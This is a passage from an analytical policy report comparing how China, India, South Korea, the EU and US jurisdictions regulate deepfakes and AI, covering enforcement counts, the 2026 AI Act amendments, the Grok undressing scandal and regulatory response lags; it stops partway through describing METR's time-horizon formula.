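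The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural", but they would matter a great deal because an advisory needs neither a draft nor a comment period. If the new rule had applied in March 2024, a platform that launched an untested model without permission could have risked losing its safe harbour. It would have had a defence, since the draft requires each advisory to name its legal basis and be consistent with the Act and the rules, neither of which contains a licensing scheme for AI models. But the platform would have had to make that argument in court.

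The ministry extended the comment period twice, to 7 May, and added a proposal that a label stay visible for the whole length of a video, according to Outlook Money's *MeitY proposes continuous label visibility on full duration of AI-generated content* (2026). It had dropped the draft's precise label size in February, but by April it was proposing a new precise requirement. In late August the clause on advisories was still a proposal, although an official said the ministry might finalise it separately from the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

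The government continued to issue advisories in the meantime. In early November, it advised streaming services and news sites to take greater care in nine areas, including AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). Television channels had received similar directions less than two weeks earlier.

Amnesty International wants the March draft withdrawn altogether. Its *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) argues that successive amendments since 2021 have widened state control and reduced safeguards. But on the day it released the synthetic media draft, the ministry also finalised an amendment that does not fit this pattern. The change, described in NeGD's official notice *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021*, was meant to make takedown orders more transparent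 and accountable. Four months later, the ministry cut the time for obeying those orders from 36 hours to three, which leaves platforms little time to use any safeguard.

Indian courts have ruled both for and against the government on these rules. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 amendment that would have let a government unit identify false statements about the government's own work. A year later the Karnataka High Court rejected a challenge by the social network X to the government's system for sending takedown notices under section 79. The second decision matters more for synthetic media because the three-hour deadline runs from such notices.

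### South Korea's three statutes

South Korea's parliament passed three measures that deal with synthetic media in just over a year.

| Measure | Passed | In force | Main provision | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election law amendment | December 2023 | 29 January 2024 | No realistic deepfakes for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote | Seven years in prison, or a fine of 50 million won (about 35,000 US dollars) |
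| Sexual crimes law amendment | September 2024 | October 2024 | Crime to make, share, possess or watch sexual deepfakes | Seven years for making or sharing; three for possessing or watching |
| AI Basic Act | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Companies must tell users about generative AI and label its output | Fine of 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars) |

South Korea bans realistic AI-made campaign videos in the 90 days before an election, even if they are labelled. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March. Until then, a candidate could use an AI-made video of herself if a label identified it as artificial. Obvious cartoons remained lawful even after 5 March. The National Election Commission, an independent constitutional body, looks for violations and asks platforms to delete them.

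The 2024 criminal amendment followed reports that summer of Telegram chat rooms where users, many of them teenagers, traded fake nude images of classmates and teachers. South Korea had made sexual deepfakes a crime in 2020, but prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute them, so a student caught with fake images of a classmate could say he had made them only for himself. About a month after the scandal broke, parliament removed this requirement, raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven and made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes.

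The AI Basic Act is closer to the EU's approach of one broad statute. Besides labelling duties, it sets requirements for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring, and safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. But its labelling duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer it in their services. A person who makes a deepfake with an app and posts it online has no duty under the act to keep the label, so election and criminal laws still have to cover most malicious users.

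The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so fines are unlikely before late January 2027. In the meantime, officials can advise companies and ask for corrections. The grace period gives firms time to adapt, as did the five and a half months between the publication of China's labelling rule and the date it took effect. It also means nobody can yet judge the act by its penalties.

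### A ministry and a parliament compared

India can revise its rules quickly because one ministry can rewrite them under the Information Technology Act of 2000, which predates deepfakes. The ministry can do this at any time, without waiting for a scandal, and can add to a draft after consultation has closed, as it did with the deadlines. But it can only elaborate on the Act, so its main threat is the loss of safe harbour, which is why its rules work through platforms.

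South Korea's parliament can create crimes punishable by prison, which no Indian ministry can do by rule. It moved fastest when a narrow problem had alarmed nearly everyone. The election amendment took effect less than six weeks after the vote, and the criminal amendment took about three weeks. The AI Basic Act, which affects a whole industry, took almost 13 months to come into force and began with a grace period. China has followed the same pattern of quick narrow rules and a slow general law.

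The Korean amendments also last longer. Korean candidates could rely on much the same election rule in 2026 as in 2024. In India, companies and users have had to keep track of one set of synthetic media rules, a correction, an official list of questions and answers and two rounds of further proposals, all within three months of February 2026.

### Deletions, complaints and arrests

South Korea publishes far more enforcement figures than India. In the first 19 days of the election ban, from 29 January to 16 February 2024, the election commission found 129 deepfakes that it considered illegal, according to The Korea Herald's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). By the eve of the April vote, it had asked platforms to delete 384 deepfakes and had issued one warning and two requests for compliance. Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election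 Campaigns Rampant Online* reports these figures alongside 72,964 deletion requests under the general article on online campaigning, which means deepfakes made up roughly one request in 190.

The final count for 2024 was 388. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos* reports that it was 10,510 in the presidential election of June 2025, a 27-fold increase. Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* reports that the commission had made more than 10,300 requests by 28 May 2026, six days before the local elections, and that officials expected the total to pass that of 2025.

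Few of these cases went further than a request to delete. Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes* reports that the commission made its first complaint to the police under the deepfake provisions on 9 February 2026, more than two years after they took effect. The two national elections before then had produced 10,898 deletion requests. The commission accused a candidate of spreading false information with a deepfake, and he gave up his candidacy two weeks later. His case arose before that year's 90-day ban had begun. When the 2026 count of deletion requests stood at 8,832, the commission had made two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation, and had issued 32 warnings, or about one stronger measure for every 250 deletion requests.

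The police figures are larger, but they also count ordinary lies and rumours with no AI involved. Police had caught 371 people for spreading false election claims by 13 April 2026 and 921 by 27 May, according to Digital Today. The total does not show how many of them prosecutors later charged.

South Korean police recorded 156 sexual deepfake cases in 2021, 160 in 2022, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. They arrested 682 people in 2024, 548 of them teenagers, and recorded another 1,553 cases in the twelve months to October 2025. The criminal law therefore reached offenders much more often than the election law did.

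### Why rising counts do not measure harm

These figures do not show whether harm rose or fell, because each depends on how hard officials looked. For the 2026 elections, the interior ministry and the National Forensic Service introduced an AI model to detect deepfakes, according to Say Hi Korean's *AI crackdown seeks to prevent deepfake fraud in local elections* (2026). Police had set up specialised teams nationwide in February. The commission put all its available enforcement staff to work in the last days of the campaign, according to Yang's *Election watchdog vows all-out enforcement push in final stretch of local elections* (2026). These efforts would raise the count even if the number of deepfakes stayed the same.

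Suppose people post 2,000 illegal deepfakes during one election, and officials find 10 per cent of them and send 200 deletion requests. At the next election people post 1,500, but better software finds 40 per cent, so officials send 600 requests. Requests have tripled while deepfakes have fallen by a quarter. The software could also find more clips that were harmless and that few people had watched. A count of posts gives a video with 12 views the same weight as one with two million, and one video shared by 50 accounts may lead to 50 requests.

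Platforms also do not always comply with deletion requests. They had left 11,105 illegal election posts online despite requests from the commission, some for nearly four years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*, which draws on data that a member of parliament obtained. This is about 4 per cent of the 251,379 illegal posts of all kinds, not only deepfakes, that the commission detected in four elections from 2022 to 2025. The problem was worst on foreign platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, over which a national regulator has the least power.

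The counts of sexual deepfakes have the same weakness. In 2024 the scandal led more victims to come forward, police began a special crackdown and parliament widened the offence, all within a few months. Still, enforcement alone probably does not explain the figures. The commission's deletion requests for election deepfakes rose 27-fold in just over a year while the tools for making video became much better and cheaper, so more deepfakes were probably circulating, though nobody knows how many more. It is also unknown whether they changed any votes, or whether there would have been still more without the ban.

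The effects of India's rules are harder still to judge. Large platforms must publish monthly reports on complaints and removals, but the IT Rules do not require them to count synthetic content separately. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the junior IT minister told parliament that the government had strengthened its rules, and pointed to the shorter deadlines for platforms to act on complaints and orders. Those deadlines do not show how many victims never complained, or how many people had seen a video before the platform received a complaint or an order.

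## How have the European Union and the United States revised their rules?

The European Union put its main rules for AI into a single statute, the AI Act, and amended it in 2026. American legislators have mostly passed separate laws for separate problems, much as China's ministries do, but judges can strike those laws down and the federal government can try to override state laws. In both places, some of the largest changes affected duties that had not yet taken effect.

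### The AI Act and the models it left out

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, imposed strict requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, and required people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The drafters assumed each system had an intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so its developer could have escaped most duties even if thousands of businesses had built high-risk tools on it.

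The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both had to agree to the text. The Council settled its position in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and left most of the detail on general-purpose systems to a later measure. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed putting duties directly on the developers of large models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted this proposal and argued for codes of conduct instead.

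The December 2023 compromise sets two levels of duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some relief for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal, and the duties on general-purpose models applied a year later.

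The EU's slow process helped in this case, because it could add general-purpose models to a law it had not yet finished when ChatGPT appeared, whereas China had to write another rule.

The Act leaves the details of these duties to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from about a thousand participants. The Code was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties took effect. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission could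 not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so compliance in the first year depended largely on their willingness to cooperate.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Eight months is quick for an EU law. The institutions had a deadline of 2 August, when the Act's main duties on high-risk systems were due to apply.

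*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, gives two reasons for delaying those duties: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. A firm selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to prove that its product was accurate and robust without an agreed way to measure either. China, by contrast, let its generative AI rule take effect before the tests were ready.

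| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
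| Disclosure of deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendments also relaxed some duties permanently. Companies that build or use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it. Most of the Act no longer applies to AI in machinery, which now falls under the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must update those rules by August 2028.

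In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay leaves most of those demands in place. People who want strong protection object to the delay itself, because job applicants must wait another 16 months for safeguards that legislators approved in 2024.

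### When Europeans must label deepfakes

The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. It falls on "deployers", people or organisations that use an AI system in the course of their work. An advertising agency that makes a realistic video of an actor must disclose that the video is artificial. A teenager who makes a fake video of a teacher for fun is not a deployer, so he does not have to label it under the Act. In evidently artistic or satirical works, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough.

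A separate duty requires developers to put machine-readable marks on their systems' output. The official text gives the extra four months, to 2 December, only for this duty and only to developers whose systems were on the market before 2 August. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* instead describes the extension as applying to all of Article 50, which contains both duties.

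The EU has avoided setting one format for marks on AI-generated content, whereas China has a mandatory one. The Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it may set common rules. The AI Act does not require platforms to look for marks.

### The ban on "nudification" tools

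The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. The Parliament pressed for one after the scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok early in 2026. A lead negotiator called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" when the institutions reached a deal in May, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports.

Developers may not sell or release a system intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. They also may not release a general image tool that can foreseeably be used to make such material if it lacks reasonable safeguards. For example, a developer breaks the ban by releasing an unfiltered image editor that undresses anyone in a photograph on request, even if it advertises the product for holiday photos. If the developer has installed up-to-date filters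 that a determined user occasionally defeats, the product stays lawful as long as the developer corrects the misuse it learns of. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

The ban excludes cartoons, medical uses and images in which intimate parts stay covered. It would therefore miss some of the images that caused the scandal, many of which showed women in bikinis. Legislators kept it narrow partly to protect freedom of expression, and they describe it in the text as "closely tailored". Other laws can still apply to the remaining images, including national laws on privacy and on the right to one's own image. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, creating and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

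### California's election laws in court

California was early to regulate election deepfakes. Its 2019 law, AB 730, barred people from knowingly or recklessly distributing a deceptive video or recording of a candidate within 60 days of an election in order to deceive voters or damage the candidate's reputation. The law exempted material labelled as manipulated. It was due to expire in 2023, but the legislature extended it to 2027.

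In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two broader laws. AB 2839 extended the covered period before an election to 120 days and let many more people sue those who shared deceptive material. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such material around elections and to give users a way to report it.

Newsom linked AB 2839 to a video by Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, that used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris, then the Democratic presidential candidate, appear to call herself the "ultimate diversity hire". But the bill dated from February, months before the video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Kohls sued, and Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 about two weeks after Newsom signed it, so California had no broad ban for the 2024 election.

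The satirical website The Babylon Bee also sued, and Musk's social network X challenged AB 2655. Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025 for different reasons:

- He ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. He gave no opinion on whether it also violated free speech.
- He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025), he accepted that protecting elections was a compelling aim but found that California had less restrictive ways to pursue it.

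AB 2839 exempted satire if it carried a label, but Mendez held that the label requirement compelled people to speak. In his 2024 order he had found that the label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video, because the law set its size by the largest text shown. He also found the law too vague, since speakers could not tell which content might harm an election, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by HLLI, the law group that represents Kohls. The state appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026.

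An American court would very likely strike down an election ban like South Korea's, which covers even labelled deepfakes. The judge in the California case protected voters' freedom to mock candidates in realistic videos, but the state lost its broadest tool against realistic videos meant to deceive.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress has acted on a narrower problem, the publication of intimate images without consent. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images and expressly covers those made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a minor. Senators had introduced the bill in June 2024, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

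The US Take It Down Act's criminal ban on publishing intimate images without consent took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare for its removal rule. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces this rule. India now gives platforms two hours for similar complaints.

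The Act covers publication, so it does not punish someone who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it. It also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, and gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people could use false requests to remove lawful speech. Still, the Act is easier to defend in court than California's rules, because private sexual images have a much weaker claim to constitutional protection than jokes about a presidential candidate, and Section 230 does not prevent Congress from passing a new federal law.

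### Colorado replaces a law before it starts

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users had to run risk management programmes and carry out annual impact assessments.

Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed Colorado's AI law and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in the regular session of 2025, and in a special session that summer they agreed only to delay the law to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A working group from the legislature, the governor's office and the attorney general's office then looked for a compromise.

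The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many technology companies argued the law would drive businesses away from the state. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026) reports that a federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026, in a lawsuit involving xAI and the US Department of Justice. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

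The new law covers only automated technology used to make "consequential decisions". According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the risk programmes and the annual assessments. Some of this was sensible, because a small employer could hardly know what "reasonable care" meant for software it had bought from someone else. But people who suspect that a program unfairly rejected them lose the protection aimed most directly at their problem. Colorado has now set three start dates, and as of early December 2026 no company had been required to comply with either law.

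The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name and directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court.

### How governments responded to Grok

From late December 2025, users of X could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them, and the chatbot posted the result publicly. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that this produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that number from a sample, and its count covered the broader category of sexualised images of children. Australia's online safety regulator found that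 the examples involving children it had reviewed did not meet the country's legal threshold for abuse material. Nobody disputes that Grok produced sexual images of real people on a very large scale.

The episode is useful for comparison because governments faced the same product at the same time. Most of the responses below are reported in The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), which carries a Reuters round-up, and in Ng and Tarigan's Associated Press report, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026).

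| Government | Within days (by 15 January) | Within weeks (by 10 February) | Powers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Ordered X to remove images and report back within 72 hours | Issued new rules on synthetic media | Existing platform rules, then amended ones |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on conditions | Existing law, including its ban on pornography |
| Malaysia | Sent notices to X and xAI; blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access after X added safeguards | Existing powers of the communications regulator |
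| Philippines | Announced a block on 15 January | Restored access after a pledge to remove the editing tools | Existing cybercrime law |
| United Kingdom | Media regulator opened an investigation; ministers promised a new crime | Privacy regulator opened its own investigation | Existing online safety and data protection laws |
| European Union | Ordered X to preserve documents about Grok | Opened a formal investigation on 26 January | Digital Services Act, its existing law on platforms |
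| France | Ministers referred images to prosecutors | Prosecutors' cybercrime unit raided X's Paris office | Existing criminal law |

California's governor and attorney general demanded answers from xAI on 14 January. The federal Take It Down Act already applied to users who posted the images, but its 48-hour removal duty would not take effect for another four months.

Almost every government relied on existing law in January. The Southeast Asian governments moved fastest because officials could cut off the service first and settle the legal questions later. Malaysia's regulator said its block would last "while legal and regulatory processes are ongoing". According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, access would return once the companies improved their safeguards. Indonesia ended its block on 1 February, after X committed in writing to comply with local law. ContentAsia's *Malaysia,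 Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) had reported Indonesia's access as restored a week earlier, but the ministry announced the restoration on 1 February.

The effect on xAI is harder to establish. The company limited image editing to paying users before any country had blocked Grok. On 14 January, after the first two blocks and the start of the British investigation, it stopped users from making images of people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", without listing those jurisdictions. Pressure from several directions and bad publicity probably contributed. But the wording suggests that people in countries with a clear prohibition gained the most, whether or not their government had blocked Grok.

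After these first weeks, the European cases slowed. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, warned tech companies in September that they had only weeks left to put measures against intimate deepfakes in place. By mid-October it was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation. The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December, more than ten months after it opened its case. The EU agreed a new ban and brought it into force in less time than the Commission has spent on this case under existing law.

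Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual reports, and none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. Her argument is persuasive on Grok, but the new ban also reaches makers of small undressing apps, whom the duties on very large platforms do not cover. The amendments may help with Grok too, because they make the Commission responsible for supervising AI systems embedded in very large platforms.

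### What the slow steps protected

Some causes of the EU's slowness were more valuable than others. Negotiation between the institutions added general-purpose models to the AI Act and the nudification ban to the amendments. It also allowed time for exceptions that a hurried ban might have missed. For example, companies and evaluators may still test whether a model will produce child abuse material, provided national law gives them a defence. The late standards, by contrast, protected nobody's rights and left companies unable to prepare, which gave the institutions good reason to delay.

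An EU investigation takes time partly because the company has a right to defend itself. Under the 2026 amendments, companies that the Commission's AI Office investigates can see the evidence against them, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. These safeguards matter most when a regulator is wrong or has political motives. They do not fully explain the delay over Grok. Vergnolle notes that the US administration is putting intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less.

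American courts protected speech in California within weeks, so constitutional review can be quick. The delay came from the legislature's choice of a broad law that a judge then rejected. In Colorado, industry pressure exposed defects in the 2024 law, but it also gave companies that opposed any duty a reason to keep negotiating. Those companies lost nothing with each postponement, while the people the law was meant to protect had no comparable way to speed it up.

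## How long after each technology did its rules arrive?

Colorado's 2024 AI law never bound anyone, whereas China's generative AI rule took effect 36 days after the ministries signed it. Comparing governments more systematically requires both the drafting time and the response lag. Most drafting times can be calculated from official dates, but estimating the response lag takes judgement because nobody announces the day a technology comes into wide use.

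The table uses the same starting date for all governments that faced the same technology. The "final text" date is when officials signed or issued the text or, in South Korea, when parliament passed it. Korean committees usually merge several members' bills, so the Korean measures have no single first draft.

| Rule | Wide public use | First draft | Final text | In force | Drafting time | Response lag |
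|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: online audio and video | Jan 2018 | None known | Nov 2019 | 1 Jan 2020 | Unknown | 2.0 years |
| China: recommendation algorithms | Dec 2016 | 27 Aug 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 | 1 Mar 2022 | 186 days | 5.2 years |
| China: deep synthesis | Jan 2018 | 28 Jan 2022 | 25 Nov 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | 347 days | 5.0 years |
| China: generative AI | 30 Nov 2022 | 11 Apr 2023 | 10 Jul 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 126 days | 258 days |
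| China: labels | Covered by earlier rules | 14 Sep 2024 | 7 Mar 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 352 days | None of its own |
| China: AI companions | Sep 2022 | 27 Dec 2025 | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 Jul 2026 | 200 days | 3.8 years |
| India: synthetic media | Jan 2018 | 22 Oct 2025 | 10 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 121 days | 8.1 years |
| South Korea: sexual deepfakes | Jan 2018 | Merged bills | Mar 2020 | 25 Jun 2020 | Unknown | 2.4 years |
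| South Korea: election deepfakes | Jan 2018 | Merged bills | 20 Dec 2023 | 29 Jan 2024 | Unknown | 6.0 years |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 30 Nov 2022 | Merged bills | 26 Dec 2024 | 22 Jan 2026 | Unknown | 3.1 years |
| EU: general-purpose models | 30 Nov 2022 | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | 1,564 days | 2.7 years |
| EU: deepfake disclosure | Jan 2018 | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 1,929 days | 8.5 years |
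| EU: ban on "nudification" tools | Jun 2019 | Early 2026 | Jul 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | Under a year | 7.4 years |
| California: election deepfakes | Jan 2018 | 2019 | Oct 2019 | 1 Jan 2020 | Under a year | 2.0 years |
| US Congress: intimate images | Jan 2018 | Jun 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 19 May 2025 (crime); 19 May 2026 (platforms) | 11 and 23 months | 7.3 years |
| Colorado: automated decisions | No clear date | Apr 2024 | 14 May 2026 (replacement) | 1 Jan 2027 | 2.7 years | Still open |

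The AGORA database's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) lists 7 March 2025 as the date China's labelling rule was both proposed and enacted. The drafting time calculated from that record would be 178 days, about half the true figure.

### Choosing the starting dates

The delay for recommendation feeds runs from December 2016, when Toutiao was China's most popular news app and the *People's Daily* attacked its lack of an editor. For deepfakes it runs from January 2018, when a free program called FakeApp let people with no coding skills swap faces in a video. For the nudification ban it runs from June 2019, when DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs, appeared. For generative AI the obvious starting date is ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, because earlier text and image generators had far fewer users.

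It is harder to set a start date for AI companions. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, but Microsoft had launched Xiaoice, a chatbot with the personality of a teenage girl, in China in 2014. No start date is defensible for the technology covered by Colorado's law, since lenders and employers used automated scoring long before anyone called it AI.

Other reasonable choices change some results a great deal.

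| Rule | Lag in the main table | Another starting date | New lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: recommendation algorithms | 5.2 years | Toutiao's launch, August 2012 | 9.6 years |
| China: deep synthesis | 5.0 years | The face-swapping app Zao, August 2019 | 3.4 years |
| China: generative AI | 258 days | Baidu's Ernie Bot, by invitation, 16 March 2023 | 152 days |
| China: generative AI | 258 days | Ernie Bot open to everyone, 31 August 2023 | Rule came 16 days earlier |
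| China: AI companions | 3.8 years | Xiaoice, 2014 | 12 years |
| India: synthetic media | 8.1 years | Faked video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna, November 2023 | 2.3 years |

How India compares depends almost entirely on the starting date. Counting from 2018 makes the government look negligent, but few Indians had any contact with deepfakes then. Counting from the Mandanna video, which spread nationwide and led the prime minister to warn publicly about the technology, India was faster than China had been after Zao.

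China's generative AI rule came quickly, whichever date is used to measure the lag. If anything, 258 days overstates the lag, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China and the rule took effect before Baidu opened its own chatbot to everyone.

The end of the interval also depends on which rule counts as the first. If the deep synthesis rule counts as the first on chatbots, the lag was 41 days from ChatGPT's release, because the rule already covered generated text when it took effect. Its duties fitted chatbots badly, though. China took years to write a detailed rule on face-swapping, but its first binding provisions on deepfakes were in the hurried audio and video rule of 2019, which took effect on 1 January 2020, 124 days after Zao appeared. California's first election deepfake law took effect on the same day.

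The EU's 1,564 days run from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which contained no duties for developers of general-purpose models. If the count starts instead on 14 June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its version with such duties, the interval falls to 780 days. This is still six times as long as China took for its generative AI rule.

### Chinese drafting has not steadily sped up

China's five main rules took, in order, 186, 347, 126, 352 and 200 days to go from published draft to taking effect. The latest took two weeks longer than the first. Sheehan also counts a rule on facial recognition among China's main AI regulations, and it took longer than any of the five. The CAC published its draft on 8 August 2023, and the final version took effect 663 days later, on 1 June 2025.

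Drafting time combines the writing of a rule with the notice that companies get before they must obey it.

| Chinese rule | Wide use to draft | Draft to final text | Final text to force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 4.7 years | 126 days | 60 days |
| Deep synthesis | 4.0 years | 301 days | 46 days |
| Generative AI | 132 days | 90 days | 36 days |
| Labels | Not applicable | 174 days | 178 days |
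| AI companions | 3.3 years | 104 days | 96 days |

Half of the labelling rule's 352 days was notice. The first three rules gave an average of 47 days' notice before taking effect, and the last two gave an average of 137. The CAC may therefore have become somewhat faster at finishing rules while allowing more time before they take effect, but five rules are too few to establish a trend.

The wait before a draft matters more than differences in drafting time. For feeds and companions, more than 85 per cent of the response lag had passed before the CAC published a draft. Halving the drafting time would have cut the companion rule's 46-month lag by about three months.

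### Why was the generative AI rule so quick?

One explanation is that the CAC could reuse its earlier rules. By April 2023 it already had a definition of synthetic content, an algorithm registry and a model for security assessments. Pi and colleagues describe the registry as expanding from recommendation systems to large generative models.

Reusing earlier rules was not enough to make a new one quick. The labelling rule built directly on all three earlier rules and took 352 days, while the deep synthesis rule reused the registry and took 347. Reuse may explain how officials produced a draft 132 days after ChatGPT's release, but it does not explain how they finished the text in another 90.

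Another explanation is political alarm over a single, very visible product. Unlike reuse, this can explain the speed of the response to Zao in 2019. The CAC had no AI rule to copy from when Zao alarmed people, yet a binding text was in force within 124 days. South Korea's parliament took about a month to toughen its law on sexual deepfakes after the Telegram scandal. The instruction to Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms also suggests high-level concern.

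Toutiao was just as visible, yet a detailed rule took more than five years to arrive. One likely reason is that the CAC could deal with ByteDance directly. After ChatGPT, it could not summon OpenAI, and dozens of Chinese companies were preparing similar products at once, so a general rule was more practical.

The ministries also softened the draft before finalizing it, which alarm alone would not explain. Officials had a second reason to hurry, because Chinese companies could not safely launch chatbots until they knew the rules. On 28 April 2023, while the draft was still open for comment, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called both for developing general AI and for guarding against its risks. Nobody involved in the drafting has said publicly which concern determined the pace.

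The speed also came partly from postponing some of the work. The tests that made the rule's vague duties more specific appeared on 29 February 2024, 198 days after it took effect. The CAC and its standards committee took 324 days to get from the draft to the tests, close to the 352 days for the labelling rule, which took effect with its standard ready. The companion rule also took effect without a standard, so its 200 days make that process look faster than it was, too.

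### Drafting time against the pace of AI models

Drafting times of a few months are short by legal standards, but whether they are short relative to AI progress depends on how one measures it. One widely used measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each model METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

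log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

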